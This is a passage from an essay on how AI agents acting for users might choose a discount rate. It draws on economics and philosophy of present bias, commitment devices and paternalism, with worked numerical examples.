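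Sorting users into broad classes also works well for discount rates. In the earlier two-period example, an agent whose rate was one percentage point too low would cost the user only about $900 of $100,000. Classes two points wide would keep most errors within one point, and a few well-chosen questions could probably place a user in the right class.

A general self-rating predicts behavior in specific areas of life less well for patience than for risk. In the German survey, a single underlying trait explained about 60% of the variation in attitudes to risk across areas of life. The link between discount rates for money and chocolate is much weaker. De Oliveira and Jacobson also found that people who rated themselves as patient did not schedule their work significantly more patiently. A separate question for each area would be a better starting point.

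Feedback is also harder to use. A travel agent can ask after a few bookings whether the layovers were too long. An agent that saves too much for a 30-year-old will not get the user's final judgment for decades, when it is too late to correct the mistake. So feedback could work for refunds and appointments, but long-term saving would need another check, such as a projection of what the user could spend each year.

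### The case for following the revealed rate

The best reason to follow a user's own discount rate is autonomy. The money and time belong to the user, and adults are generally entitled to enjoy things sooner even if others would wait. According to a review that Clatterbuck and colleagues quote, many welfare economists judge people's welfare by the preferences their behavior reveals, mainly to avoid paternalism.

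People's tastes and circumstances also differ widely. Published estimates of yearly discount rates range from zero to thousands of percent. Much of that range reflects differences in method, but a single rate is still unlikely to suit everyone. *The Basic B*** Effect* (2025) reports that delegating choices to language models can make people less distinct from one another. Personalization has a drawback too, since personalized agents tended to keep each person within their existing tastes and reduced the variety of their choices. For example, an agent that learned a thrifty user's average rate might never book an occasional expensive holiday.

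Deference also avoids having to settle the ideal rate. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) compares two ways for a language model to vote on a person's behalf. As a delegate, the model predicts how the person would vote. As a trustee, it estimates the short-term and long-term effects on the person and combines them, so its vote depends on the weight given to the long term. Someone has to choose that weight, and philosophers have not agreed on one.

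The most serious objection is that choices may not show preferences. A 40% rate inferred from behavior could come from an empty bank account, a doubtful payer or poor foresight, rather than a wish to have things sooner for its own sake. If the user is short of cash, taking the $1,000 may be right this month, but the 40% rate will be wrong once the user has savings. Copying the user is a mistake even now if the cause is poor foresight.

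The objection weakens the case for using an inferred rate more than the case for respecting autonomy. A user who has seen the agent's forecast, knows that a cheap loan is available and still wants the $1,000 has made a decision, and respect for autonomy is a strong reason to carry it out. But if the agent infers a rate of 40% from the user's old purchases and applies it to their pension without telling them, the user hasn't made any decision about the pension.

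## Users who are impatient now but patient about later

Even a user who has seen every forecast may give an agent two conflicting instructions. A user with β–δ discounting, where β = 0.7 and δ = 1, gives anything in the future 70% of the weight it would have now, however far off it is. Suppose this user also spends each payment when it arrives and values every dollar equally.

| Choice | Value of the $1,000 | Value of the $1,200 | What the user prefers |
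|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 today or $1,200 in a year | 1,000 | 0.7 × 1,200 = 840 | The $1,000 |
| $1,000 in one year or $1,200 in two | 0.7 × 1,000 = 700 | 0.7 × 1,200 = 840 | The $1,200 |

Economists call this a preference reversal. To give up $1,000 today, the user needs at least $1,429 in a year, which implies a discount rate of 43%. When the payments are one and two years away, anything above $1,000 is enough, which implies a rate of zero. The lecture slides *Behavioural Economics* describe a 2007 experiment that found a similar pattern among very thirsty people. 60% chose juice now over twice as much in five minutes, but only 30% chose juice in 20 minutes over twice as much in 25.

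Now suppose the user told the agent a year ago to wait for the $1,200. Today the $1,000 is available, and the user tells the agent to take it, though nothing else has changed.

### Which instruction to follow

The simplest rule is to follow the latest instruction, so the agent takes the $1,000. This works well when circumstances have changed, because today's instruction can reflect a bill that the user did not expect last year. But under this rule, this user's plans to wait will always fail. The outcome also depends on when the agent asks. If the user is impatient only about the next few days, they will say to wait when asked a week ahead but to take the money when asked on the day. A provider that earns fees on savings could therefore have the agent ask early, so that the user chooses to wait.

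Another answer is to remove β and keep δ. In *Doing It Now or Later*, O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999) give the example of a choice between seven hours of unpleasant work on April 1 and eight hours on April 15. They suggest that almost everyone would choose the seven hours if asked in February, but that most people would put the work off if asked on April 1. They treat the February preference as the preference of the person's "long-run self." Without β, the $1,200 is worth 1,200 and the $1,000 is worth 1,000, so the agent waits.

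This standard still discounts later payments, so it does not always favor waiting or meet the ideal of caring equally about all times. If the user's δ were 0.8, the later payment would be worth $960 without β, and the agent would take the earlier $1,000.

The weak point of discounting by δ alone is the assumption that β is a mistake. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, note that some people trust the earlier choice because it is free of temptation, while others trust the later one because people fully appreciate a reward only when it is in front of them. Choices alone cannot show which view is right. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object more generally to treating a person as a rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychology. If there is no such agent, β is as much a part of the user as δ is.

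Bernheim and Rangel propose relying only on comparisons that hold in every frame. A frame is a feature of the choice situation, such as its timing, that should not affect which option is better. By their standard, option A is better than option B if the person never chooses B when both are available. In the example, the user chooses each option at one of the two dates, so neither is better.

They also prove a general test for β–δ users. Plan A is better than plan B if A is worth more even when its benefits shrink by βδ in every period (the harsher scale) and B's shrink by β only once (the milder scale). Seen from last year, the $1,200 fails this test against the $1,000 because it is worth 0.7 × 0.7 × 1,200 = 588 on the harsher scale, while the $1,000 is worth 700 on the milder one. The $1,000 also fails against the $1,200, because it is worth 700 on the harsher scale and the $1,200 is worth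 840 on the milder one. The later payment would have to exceed $1,429 to pass, so the test gives the agent no guidance when that payment is between $1,000 and $1,429.

If the analysis starts today, the agent should take the $1,000, because the $1,200 is discounted to $840. It seems odd that the right action depends on whether the agent was already working for the user last year. The test also becomes very weak when the periods are short. With daily periods and a mild present bias (β = 0.95), a payment in 30 days would have to exceed about $4,660 to be better than $1,000 today. Bernheim and Rangel acknowledge that the standard may help with short-term procrastination but not with retirement. They suggest excluding choices that people make when confused or manipulated, which would leave fewer conflicts.

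In *The Case for Mindless Economics*, Gul and Pesendorfer (2005) argue that choice is the only standard economists need. They think economists should explain an apparent reversal by describing more fully what the person is choosing, instead of dividing the person into a wise self and a foolish one. In their model of temptation, people choose among sets of options as well as among the options themselves. Each option has an ordinary value u and a temptation value v. A set is worth its highest u + v minus its highest v.

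Let u be 1,200 for waiting and 1,000 for taking the money, and let v be 0 for waiting and 300 for taking the money. With both options open, the user takes the money, because 1,300 is more than 1,200, and having both options is worth 1,300 − 300 = 1,000. Having only the option to wait is worth 1,200, so the user would choose in advance to remove the tempting option. Even if the temptation were only 100, so that the user resisted it, the effort of resisting would reduce the value of having both options to 1,100.

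For an agent, this means that the form of last year's instruction matters. If the user asked the agent to lock the money away, that was a choice, and the agent should keep to it. If the user only stated a plan, the option stayed open, and the agent should follow today's choice. Kőszegi and Rabin (2007) reply that economists always need further assumptions to draw conclusions about welfare from choices, even when they assume perfect rationality. With suitable assumptions, they argue, the same choices can reveal both what people want and the mistakes they make.

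| Standard | What the agent does in the example |
|---|---|
| Latest instruction | Takes the $1,000 |
| Long-run preference, without β | Waits |
| Comparisons that hold in every frame | No guidance if the choice began last year; takes the $1,000 if it begins today |
| Choice alone | Takes the $1,000, unless the user locked it away last year |

The distinction between a plan and a lock seems the most useful of these ideas in practice. The agent can ask which one the user wants when they first give the instruction, so it doesn't need to estimate β or decide which self is the real one. If the user never asked for a lock, the agent can remind them of the earlier plan and then follow the new instruction. Whether an agent may lawfully refuse a later instruction is a separate question.

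### Why some users want a lock

A sophisticated user, unlike a naive one, foresees the change of mind and may ask the agent to bind them, as in the gym example. Last year, such a user would have expected to end up with the $1,000, worth $700 to them at the time, unless something prevented it. A lock would have secured the $1,200, worth $840 to them at the time, so they should have been willing to pay up to $140 for it.

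Knowing about your own present bias does not always help. O'Donoghue and Rabin found that sophisticated people, who know about their bias, procrastinate less over unpleasant tasks than naive people do, but are quicker to take rewards too soon. Suppose a user with β = 0.7 has a voucher worth $80 now, $110 in a month, $150 in two months and $200 in three.

The naive user compares $80 with 0.7 × $200 = $140 and waits. After a month, $110 is still less than $140, so they wait again. After two months they use the voucher, because $150 is more than $140. The sophisticated user foresees that they would use the voucher after two months, so they know that in a month they would compare $110 with 0.7 × $150 = $105 and use it then. Waiting is worth only 0.7 × $110 = $77 today, so they use the voucher now for $80. An agent that locked the voucher for three months would give this user something worth $140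 today. The naive user would benefit from the lock too but sees no need for it, so an agent can't assume that users who never ask for a lock would gain nothing from one.

Field experiments show real but limited demand for ways to restrict one's own later choices. For *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006), Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin offered customers of a Philippine bank an account that blocked withdrawals until a date or a balance the customer had chosen. It paid no extra interest, but 28% of those offered it accepted. After a year, average savings had grown by 81 percentage points more among customers offered the account, whether or not they accepted, than in the control group. Women whose earlier answers showed a preference reversal were more likely to open the account.

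Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman (2010) offered Philippine smokers an account whose balance they would lose if they failed a nicotine test six months later. Only 11% signed up. Smokers offered the account were three percentage points more likely to pass the test than smokers who were not offered it.

Commitment can also backfire. Anett John (2020), in *When Commitment Fails*, studied a savings plan in the Philippines in which customers chose their own penalty for missing payments. Savings rose overall, but 55% of the customers who signed up defaulted and paid the penalty. John suggests that many knew they lacked self-control but underestimated how much, and so chose penalties too small to change their behavior. An agent that offers a commitment device should therefore check that it is strong enough to work, and perhaps advise against a weak one.

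A lock that is too strict can keep the user from money they need in an emergency. Suppose an emergency on the payment date would make $1,000 worth $1,500 to the user. Seen from the year before, a strict lock is worth 840 whether or not there is an emergency. Without a lock, the user gets 700 in normal times and 0.7 × 1,500 = 1,050 in an emergency, so the strict lock is better as long as the chance of an emergency is below 40%. A lock that opens only in emergencies is better still. If the chance of an emergency is 10%, this lock is worth 861, compared with 840 for the strict lock and 735 for no lock.

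Banks rarely offer such an exception because checking each claim is expensive. An AI agent that can read a repair bill might do it cheaply, although users would have a reason to exaggerate. A notice period makes these checks unnecessary. If users can open the lock at any time but must wait two weeks for the money, they are no longer choosing between money now and money later, so a short-lived present bias has little effect.

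### Procrastination in task graphs

Many tasks involve several steps, and a user can change their mind at each one. Kleinberg and Oren (2014), in *Time-Inconsistent Planning*, model such a task as a graph, where each link is a step that takes some effort. A naive person with present bias counts the effort of the next step in full, multiplies the effort of later steps by β, and chooses the route with the lowest total. They take one step and then choose again. In one example with β = 0.5, the easiest route takes 20 units of effort. The person sets out on a route that takes 24, changes course halfway and ends up using 26.

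Procrastination can waste far more effort than this. Suppose the effort a task takes grows by 40% for each day of delay, and β is 0.7. Doing the task today takes 1 unit of effort, and doing it tomorrow seems to take 0.7 × 1.4 = 0.98, so the user puts it off. The user faces the same comparison every day, and after ten days the task takes 29 times as much effort. Kleinberg and Oren prove that any task graph where present bias wastes this much effort must contain a large structure of the same kind.

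A small amount of help could prevent this. If an agent offers to do 3% of the work, but only today, the effort required of the user falls to 0.97 and they do the task now. If the offer also stands tomorrow, it changes nothing, because the effort required tomorrow falls as well.

An agent can also help by removing options. In another of Kleinberg and Oren's examples, a student must complete two projects in a three-week course. A week takes 1 unit of effort with no project, 4 with one and 9 with two. Finishing the course is worth 16, and β is 0.5. After a first week with no project, doing one project in each remaining week seems to take 4 + 0.5 × 4 = 6 units of effort, while leaving both to the last week seems to take 1 + 0.5 × 9 = 5.5, so the student leaves both. In the last week, the work takes 9 units and the reward seems worth only 0.5 × 16 = 8, so the student drops out. A rule that the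 first project is due by the end of week two removes the option of leaving both to the last week, and the student finishes.

Blocking a bad option does not always work. In *Structural Approach to Guiding a Present-Biased Agent*, Belova, Dementiev and colleagues (2026) describe an engineer, Bob, whose manager, Alice, wants him to complete a thorough evaluation. Bob has a β of 0.5, so his reward of 36 seems worth 18 to him. A shortcut without the evaluation takes 22 units of effort in total, another simplified route takes 26, and the thorough route takes 30. If Alice removes the shortcut, Bob takes the simplified route and still skips the evaluation. She then adds a link, which takes 1 unit of effort, from partway along the simplified route to the thorough one. When Bob gets there, switching seems to take 11 units and continuing seems to take 12, so he switches and does the evaluation.

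Alice's plan works only because Bob doesn't foresee the route he will end up taking. That route takes 31 units of effort. At the start it would have seemed to take 20.5, more than the 18 his reward seemed worth, so he would have refused to begin if he had known he would end up on it. Alice may have good reason to insist on the evaluation, but her method serves her goal and requires nine more units of effort from Bob than the shortcut.

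*How to guide a present-biased agent through prescribed tasks?* (2024) considers how a helper can steer someone through chosen tasks by adding or removing steps. Belova and colleagues prove that finding the fewest changes is NP-hard, even for graphs with a very simple structure, so no known method is fast in every case. They also give a method that is efficient when the graph is close to a tree and its routes have few distinct total costs. The problems an agent faces in managing a user's errands would probably be small enough to solve, but the agent would still need to know the user's β and the cost of each step.

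### Learning from impulsive choices

An agent that learns users' preferences from their behavior can make present bias worse. It may apply a discount rate learned from immediate choices, here 43%, to more distant ones, as in the earlier pension example. It would then pick $1,000 in one year over $1,200 in two years, even though the user would pick the $1,200.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, study this problem on media platforms. They assume that the platform wants only to make users happy, but can observe only how long they stay. Each user has an impulsive side, system 1, and a reflective side, system 2. After each item, system 1 moves on to the next with probability p, whatever system 2 wants. Otherwise system 2 decides. It stays interested after each item with probability q, and an item is worth v to it while the interest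 lasts. The time an item takes could have produced a benefit of W elsewhere. If the user visits at all, the averages are

items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In each formula, the first term covers the period when system 2 is interested, and the second covers the items the user views afterward because system 1 keeps going. The table uses v = 1.5 and W = 1.

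| Content | q | p | Items viewed | Net benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.80 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Holds real interest for longer | 0.83 | 0 | 6 | 3.0 |
| Harder to stop viewing | 0.80 | 0.50 | 6 | 1.5 |
| Harder still | 0.80 | 0.71 | 7.5 | 0 |

Two of these changes raise the number of items viewed from five to six, but one makes the user better off and the other worse off. The platform can't tell which has happened from viewing time alone. If it keeps making the content harder to stop viewing, viewing time rises until the user gets no net benefit. If it goes one step further, the user quits abruptly. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that in this case the content with the longest viewing time always leaves the user with a net benefit of zero.

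Content that is hard to stop viewing may also be more valuable. Kleinberg and colleagues compare a platform to a party host who sees an empty bowl and refills it. Guests may be glad of the refill if the bowl held salad, but if it held potato chips, they may wish the host had taken the bowl away.

Kleinberg and colleagues point out that even a browser plug-in working only for the user would make the same mistake if it had only the user's clicks to learn from. An AI agent could use other evidence. In the model, system 2 decides whether to visit in the first place, so choices that people make in advance are more informative than those they make mid-session. A shopping agent could give more weight to a list written on Sunday than to a purchase at midnight, or ask a week later whether the user was glad of the purchase.

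### Doubts about the diagnosis

An agent that sees a reversal may be wrong to attribute it to present bias. A sudden shortage of cash or careless answers can produce the same pattern. Careless answers may be why Shapiro found reversals in both directions about equally often. An agent that averages several people's steady discount rates can also produce a reversal that none of them would make.

*Competitive Credit and Present Bias* (Chatterjee and Garrett, 2026) offers an alternative in which people's preferences are consistent but their patience varies at random. Each period, a person learns how much they care about the future at that moment. They have planned for this and follow their plan, although they may overestimate how patient they will usually be.

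Suppose the user's yearly discount factor is equally likely to be 0.7 or 1, and last year they had to give one fixed instruction for today. On average, the $1,200 was worth 0.85 × 1,200 = 1,020, so they said to wait. Today the factor is 0.7, and they ask for the $1,000. These are the same two instructions as before, but in this case a lock would do harm. Averaged over the two factors, the lock is worth 1,020, while leaving the choice open is worth 1,100, because the user takes the $1,200 when patient and the $1,000 when impatient.

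Chatterjee and Garrett apply this idea to loans. Earlier work by Paul Heidhues and Botond Kőszegi explained why lenders offer good terms for early repayment and penalize late repayment when borrowers have present bias. In that work, people borrow too much and repay too late. Chatterjee and Garrett get similar contracts from consistent borrowers, but in their model people often consume too late rather than too early. This can happen even when borrowers predict their own patience correctly, and in that case a regulator facing the same constraints as lenders can't make them better off. An agent that responded to every penalty fee by urging its user to spend less now could therefore leave the user worse off.

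The two theories are hard to tell apart from behavior. In one version of the model, the person always turns out to be impatient but keeps believing that patience is possible. As that belief approaches certainty, the person becomes identical to a naive user with present bias. The agent can show such a user their record of following through on plans to wait. Someone who learns that they have abandoned nine of their last ten such plans can decide whether they want a lock, whichever theory is correct.

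### Agents that change the user's patience

An agent can try to reduce a user's impatience instead of working around it. *When and Why Hyperbolic Discounting Matters for Reinforcement Learning Interventions* (Moore, Nofshin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an app that reminds a user that physiotherapy will let them return to a favorite sport. The paper models the user as a hyperbolic discounter and the reminder as a temporary reduction in the discounting parameter k.

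For example, suppose recovery is worth 1 and is ten steps away, while watching television is worth 0.4 now. With k = 0.2 per step, recovery seems worth 1/(1 + 2) = 0.33 and the user watches television. If a reminder lowers k to 0.1, recovery seems worth 0.5 and the user exercises. (This leaves out the effort of exercising, which Moore and colleagues include.)

Their system has to decide when to send a reminder. They treat a missed reminder as worse than a needless one, which is only annoying, because without a necessary reminder the user fails to reach the goal. They prove that, under certain assumptions, a system can avoid missing any necessary reminder by deliberately modeling the user as a somewhat too impatient exponential discounter. A standard way to choose the discount rate gives a factor of e^(−k) per step, or 0.82 here, which makes recovery seem worth only 0.14. If television were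 worth 0.3, the system would send a reminder even though the user would exercise without one. Moore and colleagues derive a different rate that causes fewer needless reminders.

In simulations, this simplified model worked better than the correct hyperbolic one when the system had to learn about the user's environment as it went along. All the users were simulated, so the results don't show whether a reminder can change a real person's patience, or for how long.

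The same methods can exploit people. *Delta Matters* (Akagi and Kurashima, 2026) studies tasks such as exercising for 30 hours in a month to earn a reward. In its model, a designer can sometimes get more exercise out of a person by setting a goal that the person will work toward but abandon partway, without receiving the reward. These "exploitative rewards" work best on people with strong present bias who are otherwise patient. Akagi and Kurashima warn that such rewards could damage people's confidence and trust, and would burden some people much more than others. The effect may depend on the model, since such goals never help the designer in a related continuous-time model with hyperbolic discounting.

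One reasonable test for manipulation is whether the method would still work if the user understood it. The student's deadline passes this test because, at the start of the course, the student would weigh the effort at 1 + 0.5 × (4 + 4) = 5 and the reward at 8, and would gladly accept the rule. A truthful reminder about physiotherapy also passes. The unreachable goal and Alice's detour for Bob both fail. The test is too strict for a user who asks to be fooled, such as someone who has the agent report every deadline a day early, but that user has at least agreed to the method.

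Whether reminders harm the user also depends on who chose the goal. Moore and colleagues' view that needless reminders do little harm is plausible when the user has chosen the goal, such as recovering from an injury. But if a provider chose it, such as a larger balance in an account on which the provider earns fees, each successful reminder might leave the user worse off.

When an agent changes how patient a user is, it also changes the standard by which they judge the result. If it makes them more patient, they will probably be glad of it, but if a shopping agent makes them less patient, they may be just as content with what they bought. So their approval afterwards is weak evidence that the change was good for them. The agent should get consent beforehand, for a particular goal such as the physiotherapy, and let the user turn the reminders off.

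## Arguments for a rate the user ought to have

A user's choices can contradict each other, and their later approval may only show how patient the agent has made them. An agent could instead use a normative rate, based on an argument about how people should weigh the future. Philosophers and economists have mostly defended one of three standards: zero pure time preference, any constant rate, or the market interest rate.

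### Equal concern for every year of a life

Temporal neutrality is the view that a person should care equally about every part of their own life. Henry Sidgwick, a 19th-century utilitarian, thought that people's feelings next year should matter to them as much as their feelings in the next minute, if they could be equally sure of both. John Rawls, a critic of utilitarianism, agreed that when an event happens is not in itself a reason to care more or less about it. Callender, in *The Normative Standard for Future Discounting*, calls this the non-arbitrariness argument.

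Suppose a user can have one hour of dental pain today or two hours next month, with nothing else at stake. If they choose the two hours, they accept twice as much pain only because it comes later. A defender of neutrality about time would compare this to preferring two hours of pain to one because the two hours fall on a Tuesday.

An agent that is neutral about time can still take account of risk. In 1871 the economist William Stanley Jevons described the weight of a future pleasure as the product of its value, its probability and a factor for time preference. He thought a person of perfect good sense would keep the probability and set the time preference factor to 1. If a user has a 10% chance of dying within the year, a neutral agent gives a benefit one year away a weight of 0.9, which equals a discount rate of 11%.

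In the earlier two-period example, a user with $100,000 and a 3% rate of pure time preference spent $70,800 now and saved the rest for 30 years. A neutral agent would spend only $50,000 now. The agent's split is as bad as losing $8,600 by the user's standard, and the user's split is as bad as losing $9,100 by the neutral one, but we can't tell from these figures which standard is right.

Derek Parfit asked in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) whether a bias towards the near is irrational. He challenged people who demand neutrality between times but not between persons. Most of them think that I may care more about my own pain than about a stranger's, simply because it is mine. If a reason can depend on who I am, it is not obvious why it can't also depend on when I am choosing. A defender of neutrality between times has to explain the difference or accept that people should also be impartial between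 themselves and strangers.

Parfit also pointed out that memories, plans and character link a person closely to who they will be next year, but often only loosely to who they will be in 40 years. A person might reasonably care less about a later self with whom they have less in common. Callender notes that Arif Ahmed has defended discounting on this ground. This argument would not support one rate for everybody, since an 18-year-old will probably change more over the next decade than a 50-year-old. It also does not justify discounting over days or weeks, when people hardly change.

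Other philosophers have made a more modest reply to Rawls, which Callender accepts. Someone who can go to the opera this month or next, all else being equal, may pick this month for no reason without being irrational. This shows that an arbitrary preference can be permissible when it breaks a tie, but not that the person may give up a much better performance next month to go sooner. Callender goes further and objects that the passing of time is often very hard to separate from what comes with it, such as ageing, so it can be unclear which preferences are purely about time.

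Neutrality seems fairly convincing as a criticism of the user who chooses the two hours of pain, but it is less convincing as a requirement that a 25-year-old care as much about being 85 as about being 26.

### Neutrality about time and the Ramsey formula

An agent with no pure time preference may still need to discount money. The Ramsey formula, named after the philosopher and economist Frank Ramsey, gives the rate for money as

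r = ρ + ηg

Here ρ is the rate of pure time preference, g is the yearly growth in spending after inflation, and η measures how quickly the benefit of an extra dollar falls as spending rises. If η is 1, a person who spends 1% more gets about 1% less benefit from an extra dollar.

Suppose a neutral agent sets ρ to 0, η is 1.5, and the user's spending will grow by 2% a year. The rate is then 0 + 1.5 × 2% = 3%, so $1,200 in a year is worth $1,165 today. For a retiree who expects to spend 1% less each year, the same agent would use a rate of −1.5%, because an extra dollar will do the retiree more good later.

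Two people who agree that ρ should be zero can still disagree about how much a user should save. With g at 2%, raising η from 1 to 3 raises the discount rate from 2% to 6%. The argument for neutrality doesn't determine η, so an agent would have to learn it from the user or choose it on other grounds.

### Any constant rate

Many economists demand less than neutrality. They accept any degree of impatience, provided that people discount at a constant rate. The usual argument, which goes back to a 1955 article by Robert Strotz, is that other people can exploit anyone whose rate isn't constant.

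Suppose the user with β = 0.7 and δ = 1 will receive $1,000 in a year, and a trader offers to exchange it for $1,200 in two years. As in the lock example, the later payment is worth $140 more to the user today, so they will pay up to $140 for the exchange. A year later, the $1,000 is available immediately and is worth $160 more to them than the $1,200, so they will pay up to $160 to reverse the exchange. The user ends up with the original $1,000 but is up to $300 poorer. A constant discounter would not pay for both exchanges unless something else had changed.

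Callender argues that there is a gap between this story and the usual evidence against people's rationality. Researchers typically ask all their questions on one day. Callender interprets the answers using three conditions defined by the economist Yoram Halevy. A student who is short of money in 2026 but will have a job from 2027 might prefer $1,000 in 2026 to $1,200 in 2027, but $1,200 in 2028 to $1,000 in 2027. When 2027 comes, the student would still want to wait for the $1,200.

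| Condition | What it requires | Does the student meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Stationarity | On any one day, adding the same delay to both payments does not change the preferred one | No |
| Consistency | The preference between two payments with fixed dates does not change as time passes | Yes |
| Invariance | The choice between a payment now and one in a year is the same whenever the person makes it | No |

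Any two of stationarity, consistency and invariance imply the third. Someone who violates stationarity must therefore violate consistency or invariance, but only a violation of consistency is a change of mind that a trader could exploit. In a study that Callender describes, Janssens and colleagues (2017) asked people in rural Nigeria about the same payments on two dates. Consistency was violated by 43.4% of them, but only about half of that group also violated stationarity. More people violated invariance than either of the other conditions. An agent that tests its user on a single day therefore can't conclude that the user will reverse their plans.

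The case for a constant rate depends on invariance, which Callender suggests neutrality could justify. If dates do not matter in themselves, people's preferences should not depend on the calendar. The risk of exploitation supports consistency, and invariance and consistency together imply stationarity, which leads to exponential discounting. Callender considers this the best available argument but rejects it.

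To profit from a user whose preferences change over time, a trader must know when the user will switch and at what price, and people rarely meet such traders. The risk may be greater when a seller's AI system can learn from years of a customer's purchases. But the user's own agent could prevent the loss without changing anybody's discount rate, by warning the user before they pay for an exchange they will probably want to undo.

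Callender also thinks consistency is too much to ask of people whose tastes and knowledge change. It would be strange to buy a bright orange car today because one wanted it ten years ago. A defender could say that only the deepest preferences must stay the same, such as the preference for whichever car one will enjoy most. Callender replies that nobody could test this version, because a researcher could always attribute a change of mind to some deeper preference that stayed constant.

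A constant rate is also not always compatible with neutrality. A neutral person with a 1% chance of dying this year and a 10% chance of dying in a given year of their eighties should discount at about 1% now and about 11% in that later year. Their overall rate rises with age because their risk of dying does, and if they foresee this correctly, they will never reverse a plan.

Even if the argument for constancy worked, it would not establish which rate the agent should use. Someone who discounts at a constant 1,000% a year meets the requirement and may still ruin themselves. The user with β = 0.7 chooses as if their rate were 43% for immediate payments and zero for distant ones, and constancy doesn't favor either figure. Paul Samuelson introduced the exponential model but did not offer it as an ideal. Callender quotes him disavowing any connection between the model and welfare, and dismissing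 the idea that it could influence ethical judgments of policy.

### The market rate

The argument for the market interest rate is more practical. This rate is the price at which people can exchange money now for money later, and an agent that ignores it will make its user poorer. Fisher's landowner should therefore choose the mine over the farm, no matter how patient the landowner is.

But that argument covers only which payments to accept, not when to spend the money. Suppose two users can both save and borrow at 5%, and η is 1 for both. Under the Ramsey formula, a person's best plan is for spending to grow by (r − ρ)/η a year. A user with a ρ of 1% should increase their spending by 4% a year, and one with a ρ of 8% should reduce it by 3% a year. Both are responding correctly to the same market rate, so the agent can't use that rate to judge which of them is too impatient.

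One might argue that the market rate is a better guide than one person's feelings because it combines the judgments of millions of savers and borrowers. But it also reflects central bank policy, expected inflation and default risk. When a central bank raises interest rates, a holiday this year becomes more expensive relative to one next year. That gives the user a new reason to consider postponing the holiday, but it isn't evidence that they were wrong to want it sooner.

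### Rates from public policy

Governments publish discount rates for judging projects such as flood defenses, and a provider might want to use one. Webb (2026) compares two approaches in *Separating Discounting from Changing Utility*. A 2023 circular from the US Office of Management and Budget recommended a constant 2% a year. The UK Treasury uses 3.5% for delays of up to 30 years, 3% for 31 to 75 years, and 2.5% beyond that.

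A declining schedule can produce reversals, as hyperbolic discounting does. Suppose officials apply each British rate to the years it covers, and must choose between £1 million in 80 years and £2 million in 105 years. Today, the 2.5% rate covers all 25 years between the payments, so the later payment is equivalent to £1.08 million in 80 years, and officials prefer it. Eighty years from now, officials who still used the schedule would apply 3.5% to the same 25 years. The later payment would be worth £0.85 million, so they would take the £1 million.

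Webb asks what justifies a fixed schedule when the officials who use it change and disagree about what is valuable. Webb's answer is a condition called time tradeoff invariance, which roughly means that decision makers may differ about which outcomes are good but must compare periods of time in the same way. An agent could apply this idea to one person. If a user loses interest in travel and takes up gardening, the agent should update what it counts as a benefit, but it doesn't need a new discount rate.

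However, the reasons for a public rate do not automatically apply to one person's life. A government's impatience will harm many people who are not yet born and cannot agree to it, whereas a user who spends their savings early mostly harms themselves. The g in a public rate is the expected growth of the whole country's consumption, which may differ from the growth of this user's consumption if they are about to retire or finish medical school. The user also has a life expectancy, which a country does not have in the same sense.

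Parfit's view of personal identity narrows this difference. If a user at 85 is in some ways like another person, then the user at 25 is also placing burdens on someone who can't object. Still, the 25-year-old will become that person and so has some reason to care what happens to them, whereas an official doesn't have that reason to care about a stranger in the next century.

### When other people bear the cost

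The case for following the user's own rate depends on the user bearing the consequences. Suppose the user is a landlord who can save $300 today by skipping a repair, but doing so will lead to a leak that costs the tenant $1,000 in five years. At the user's 40% rate, the tenant's loss counts as only $186 today, so skipping the repair looks worthwhile. At 3%, it counts as $863, which is more than the $300 saved. The 40% rate describes how much the landlord minds waiting for their own money, and the agent has no reason to apply it to the tenant's loss.

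The agent should weigh the user's own benefits separately from harm to others. It can discount the benefits at the rate it has chosen for the user, and the harm at a rate that does not depend on the user's impatience. In some cases no discount rate is relevant, such as when a tenant has a right to a repair whatever it costs.

The argument for setting ρ to zero is stronger across generations than within a single life, because the person discounting the loss is not the one who will bear it. An agent may still discount for growth if future people will be richer. At 2% a year, $1,000 of harm in 100 years counts as $138 today. At the landlord's 40%, it counts as far less than a cent. The agent still need not protect future generations in every purchase. If a user wants a lawful flight, the agent could report the emissions and book it, rather than impose its own carbon tax.

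### Advice, defaults, delay and refusal

Even if the agent has found the right normative rate for a choice that affects only the user, it may have no right to impose that rate. An agent acts paternalistically when it interferes with a user's choice for the user's own good, and people object to this for two separate reasons. The user usually knows more about their own life than the agent does, and even when the agent knows better, the money and the life belong to the user.

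How serious the objection is depends on what the agent does. Suppose the user wants $1,000 today and the agent thinks they should wait for $1,200.

| Method | What the agent does | What a user who disagrees faces |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Explains the gain from waiting, then follows the user's decision | An explanation they may not want |
| Default | Waits unless the user has said otherwise | Having to notice the default and change it |
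| Delay | Asks the user to confirm tomorrow | A day's wait, or the loss of an offer that expires today |
| Refusal | Does not accept the $1,000 | Having to accept it without the agent, if they can |

Accurate advice barely restricts the user. A default is also mild if the user knows about it, but many users will have no reason to notice it if the agent decides without asking. Delay suits a decision that can still be made tomorrow, such as withdrawing a pension, but if an offer expires tonight, asking for confirmation tomorrow amounts to refusing. Refusal ranges from declining to help, which leaves the user free to act alone, to blocking the user's only access to their account.

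Parfit's argument offers some support for the stronger methods. He thought great imprudence can be morally wrong, because people should not do to their future selves what it would be wrong to do to others. On this view, an agent that refuses to empty a user's pension protects the user's future self. But the argument covers only great harm. Taking $1,000 instead of $1,200 is not a great harm, and most of an agent's everyday decisions matter even less.

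A defender of normative rates can reply that an agent with discretion has to use some standard. If a user says "Save what I can afford each month," the agent has to choose an amount, and an instruction to avoid paternalism doesn't determine which one. The agent could copy the user's past saving, follow the average for people of the same age, or plan for equal well-being in every year. Each of these sets a balance between present and future, including copying the past, which may only repeat a habit the user wants to break.

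The reply correctly shows that the agent needs a standard when the user has left a decision open, but it doesn't justify applying that standard after the user has said what they want. A normative rate therefore makes most sense as a default that the agent discloses and the user can change.

### Models that vote for other people

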